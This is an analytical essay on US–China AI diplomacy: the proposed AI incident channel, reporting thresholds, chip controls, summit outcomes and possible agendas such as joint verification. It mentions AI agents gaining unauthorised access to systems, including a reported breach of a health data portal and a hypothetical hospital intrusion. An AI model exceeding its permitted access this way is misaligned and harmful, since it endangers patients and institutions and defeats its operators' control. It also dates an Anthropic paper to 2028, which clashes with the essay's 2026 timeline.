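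The two governments did not settle on one name for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

The difference in terms could matter later, because a dialogue about superintelligence in the usual sense would focus on loss of control, while one about artificial intelligence could include factories, trade and perhaps access to chips. But Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so for now the two governments seem to mean the same thing. China could avoid a quarrel by respecting Trump's term without adopting it.

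Guo, who had complained of fearmongering on 14 September, called the dialogue an "important pathway" two weeks later and again asked for the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Trump said at the summit that he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He could accept the agreement partly because it required no slowdown.

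### What an incident channel would need

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into the computers of a Chinese hospital. The company has to notice the break-in and tell the US government, which has to decide that the case is serious enough to report and then warn Beijing. Beijing then has to believe that nobody ordered the attack. The channel is useless if any of these steps fails.

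Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both countries first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and will probably need technical staff. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

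The two suggestions would produce very different channels. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. The same breach in China would have met Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold like Triolo's would give both sides practice and a record of honest warnings, which they would need in a crisis, but it would also force companies and governments to admit more embarrassing failures. With a high threshold like Chan's, officials might first use the channel in an emergency, without knowing from experience whether the other side tells the truth.

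Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. The victim may not be able to tell which has happened, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident. Records of what the agent did could help prove that an incident was accidental but might also reveal how the model works. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

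The governments had publicly answered few of these questions. The White House announcement in September gave no starting date, list of incidents or description of what each side would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

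### Shenzhen in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and added that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Someone who strongly disapproves of one-party rule could agree with both statements and still want a hotline.

Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new rule on remote access to chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. Xi still went ahead with the meeting, and said in official handouts that the two sides should manage differences they could not yet resolve and avoid escalation.

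This is an early result for the test proposed above, which asked whether tighter controls would make China leave the talks. China did not leave immediately, but it had other reasons to go ahead. It was hosting the regional summit where the leaders met, and its trade truce with Washington was due to expire on 10 January. The better test will come when China has an embarrassing incident to report and has to decide whether to use the channel.

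Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Rediff. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but is also vaguer. It doesn't define a major military action or specify whether a human who approves hundreds of targets an hour is really taking part in the decisions. In the Chinese account, which was more general still, Xi called for preventing AI security risks and keeping AI under human control.

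BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The article lists none, and neither Bessent's remarks nor Xi's statement confirms the report, so it is weak evidence of a further agreement. On the same trip, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The magazine expected details of the incident channel to follow within days.

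It is unclear whether officials held the separate round of dialogue that was due by November. The leaders met for only an hour and had to cover trade, farm goods, Iran and oil shipments as well as AI. No agenda or list of participants has been published for the dialogue, so the firmest result of the November contacts is the principle on military decisions, which is known mainly from Bessent's account.

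### Hostility or ordinary rivalry

After six months of summits, the two governments had a dialogue, an unfinished incident channel and a broad principle. Their hostility to each other's political systems could explain why they achieved no more. Americans who consider the CCP a danger to the world would not want to share test results with it, and Chinese officials who think Washington wants to overthrow them would suspect any inspector of spying.

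Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a simpler explanation. He says the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any talks on cooperation difficult. His explanation would apply even if both countries had the same political system.

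Trump's conduct fits McGuire's explanation better. If hostility over values were the main obstacle, warmer relations between the leaders should have produced a broader agreement. In Shenzhen, Trump called Xi "my friend" and said the two countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But he still refused to slow down or accept international regulation. The Commerce Department defended its chip rule on grounds of national security and technological leadership. American decision-makers, at least, seldom appealed to democracy.

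Values may have had an earlier and less direct effect. Political arguments about repression helped build support for chip controls, which have come up repeatedly since, from the Chinese complaints in Geneva to Lee's question in September. Negotiators may also never have proposed a more ambitious agreement because Congress could block it over its members' views of the CCP. McGuire's explanation is consistent with this, since he describes how much cooperation the relationship allows but not every reason for that limit.

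Japan's challenge in memory chips during the 1980s is one example of how the United States treats a democracy that threatens its lead in an important technology. In 1987 the Reagan administration put 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese electronics because it thought Japan had broken an agreement on semiconductor trade. So ordinary rivalry can produce harsh measures against a democracy. But the two countries remained military allies throughout, which suggests that rivalry does less damage to security cooperation when neither side fears the other's government. The comparison supports each explanation only a little, because the alliance was already decades old and memory chips posed no risk of escaping human control.

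Trump's dislike of regulation is another cause, and it has little to do with China. He opposes any "globalist" limits on AI, so he would probably reject a limit on the pace of AI development even if France proposed it. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says that agricultural trade is easier to settle than AI or chips, and that governments may start with easy subjects to build trust. If these are the main reasons, a different president or a few years of successful trade deals could lead to a broader agreement on AI, even if China remained a one-party state and a close competitor.

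### Why the order of events does not prove cause

Two possible accounts of the events of September rely mainly on the summit having come shortly after Amodei's essay. One is that his warning about AI alarmed both governments and led them to agree on a hotline. The other is that his warning about China offended Beijing and kept the agreement small.

The governments had agreed in May to talk about AI, four months before he published the essay. By 14 September, reporters expected AI governance to be on the summit's agenda. A week later, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which called the exchanges candid and constructive. Bessent had also focused on an incident channel in his preparatory meetings with Chinese officials, according to InfoCom. The Hugging Face attack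 may have prompted both the essay and the governments' interest in a channel, in which case the essay need not have influenced the summit.

The second story is just as hard to test, because nobody knows what the governments would have agreed to without the essay. If Chinese negotiators had offered joint testing before 12 September and withdrawn the offer afterwards, citing Amodei, that would be good evidence of harm. No such offer is publicly known.

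The record shows that a prominent value-based argument does not make agreement impossible. Anthropic published its 2028 paper during the Beijing summit, and the governments agreed to talk. Amodei called a Chinese lead a grave danger less than two weeks before the Washington summit, and the governments agreed on a channel. But in both cases the author was a private executive whose company was in a legal fight with the administration. Beijing might react much more strongly if Trump or Bessent said the same thing during a negotiation.

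### Agendas that could survive a quarrel

China has broken off talks with the United States before. It suspended military and climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and non-proliferation over American arms sales to Taiwan. Both disputes were about Taiwan rather than the subject of the talks, so a dialogue on AI could end for the same reason even if both governments found it useful.

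Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed a minimum framework for AI that would survive competition between the two countries. The idea suits present conditions because neither government would have to stop competing or approve of the other. Its source is also encouraging, since the same ministry is responsible for the fears Chen described. But a think tank's proposal does not commit the Chinese government, and China's past suspensions give Americans reason to ask what would make this framework different.

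The items most likely to survive are those that each government would want even more when relations were bad. The Cold War hotline, for example, stayed open after the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in 1983, and in July 1984, while the talks were still suspended, the two governments agreed to add fax transmission to it. An AI incident channel could work the same way if both sides agreed in advance to keep it separate from disputes over chips and Taiwan. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be much more fragile, because a government that suspected the other of cheating would have an immediate reason to abandon it.

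In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Saad Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which the two countries already agree. They read more than 40 American and Chinese policy and corporate documents in the original languages and compared the risks each country recognised and how it proposed to manage them. They found strong or moderate overlap on algorithmic transparency, the reliability of AI systems, the involvement of many groups in governance, and the use of AI to improve safety.

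American and Chinese documents can use the same word for different policies. Transparency can mean disclosure to users, but Chinese rules also require companies to register certain algorithms with the state, which many American companies would resist. Reliability looks more promising as a basis for cooperation, because a system that ignores its instructions is a problem in either country. It also fits Bessent's plan to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, and engineers could begin with tests that neither government considers secret.

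IFP's agenda is more ambitious. It wants Washington to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for the risks of very rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying later agreements. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification technology. This preparation would be useful whether or not the two governments ever agree to limits, because without it they could not act quickly if a worse incident changed their minds.

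Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which appears to summarise the same programme, recommends combining this diplomacy with a longer American lead, to gain time and increase US leverage. That is close to Amodei's position, and Lee's question applies to it too. Joint work on verification may be the easiest part to reconcile with the rivalry, because it gives the United States a way to catch Chinese cheating and China a way to check that an American slowdown is real.
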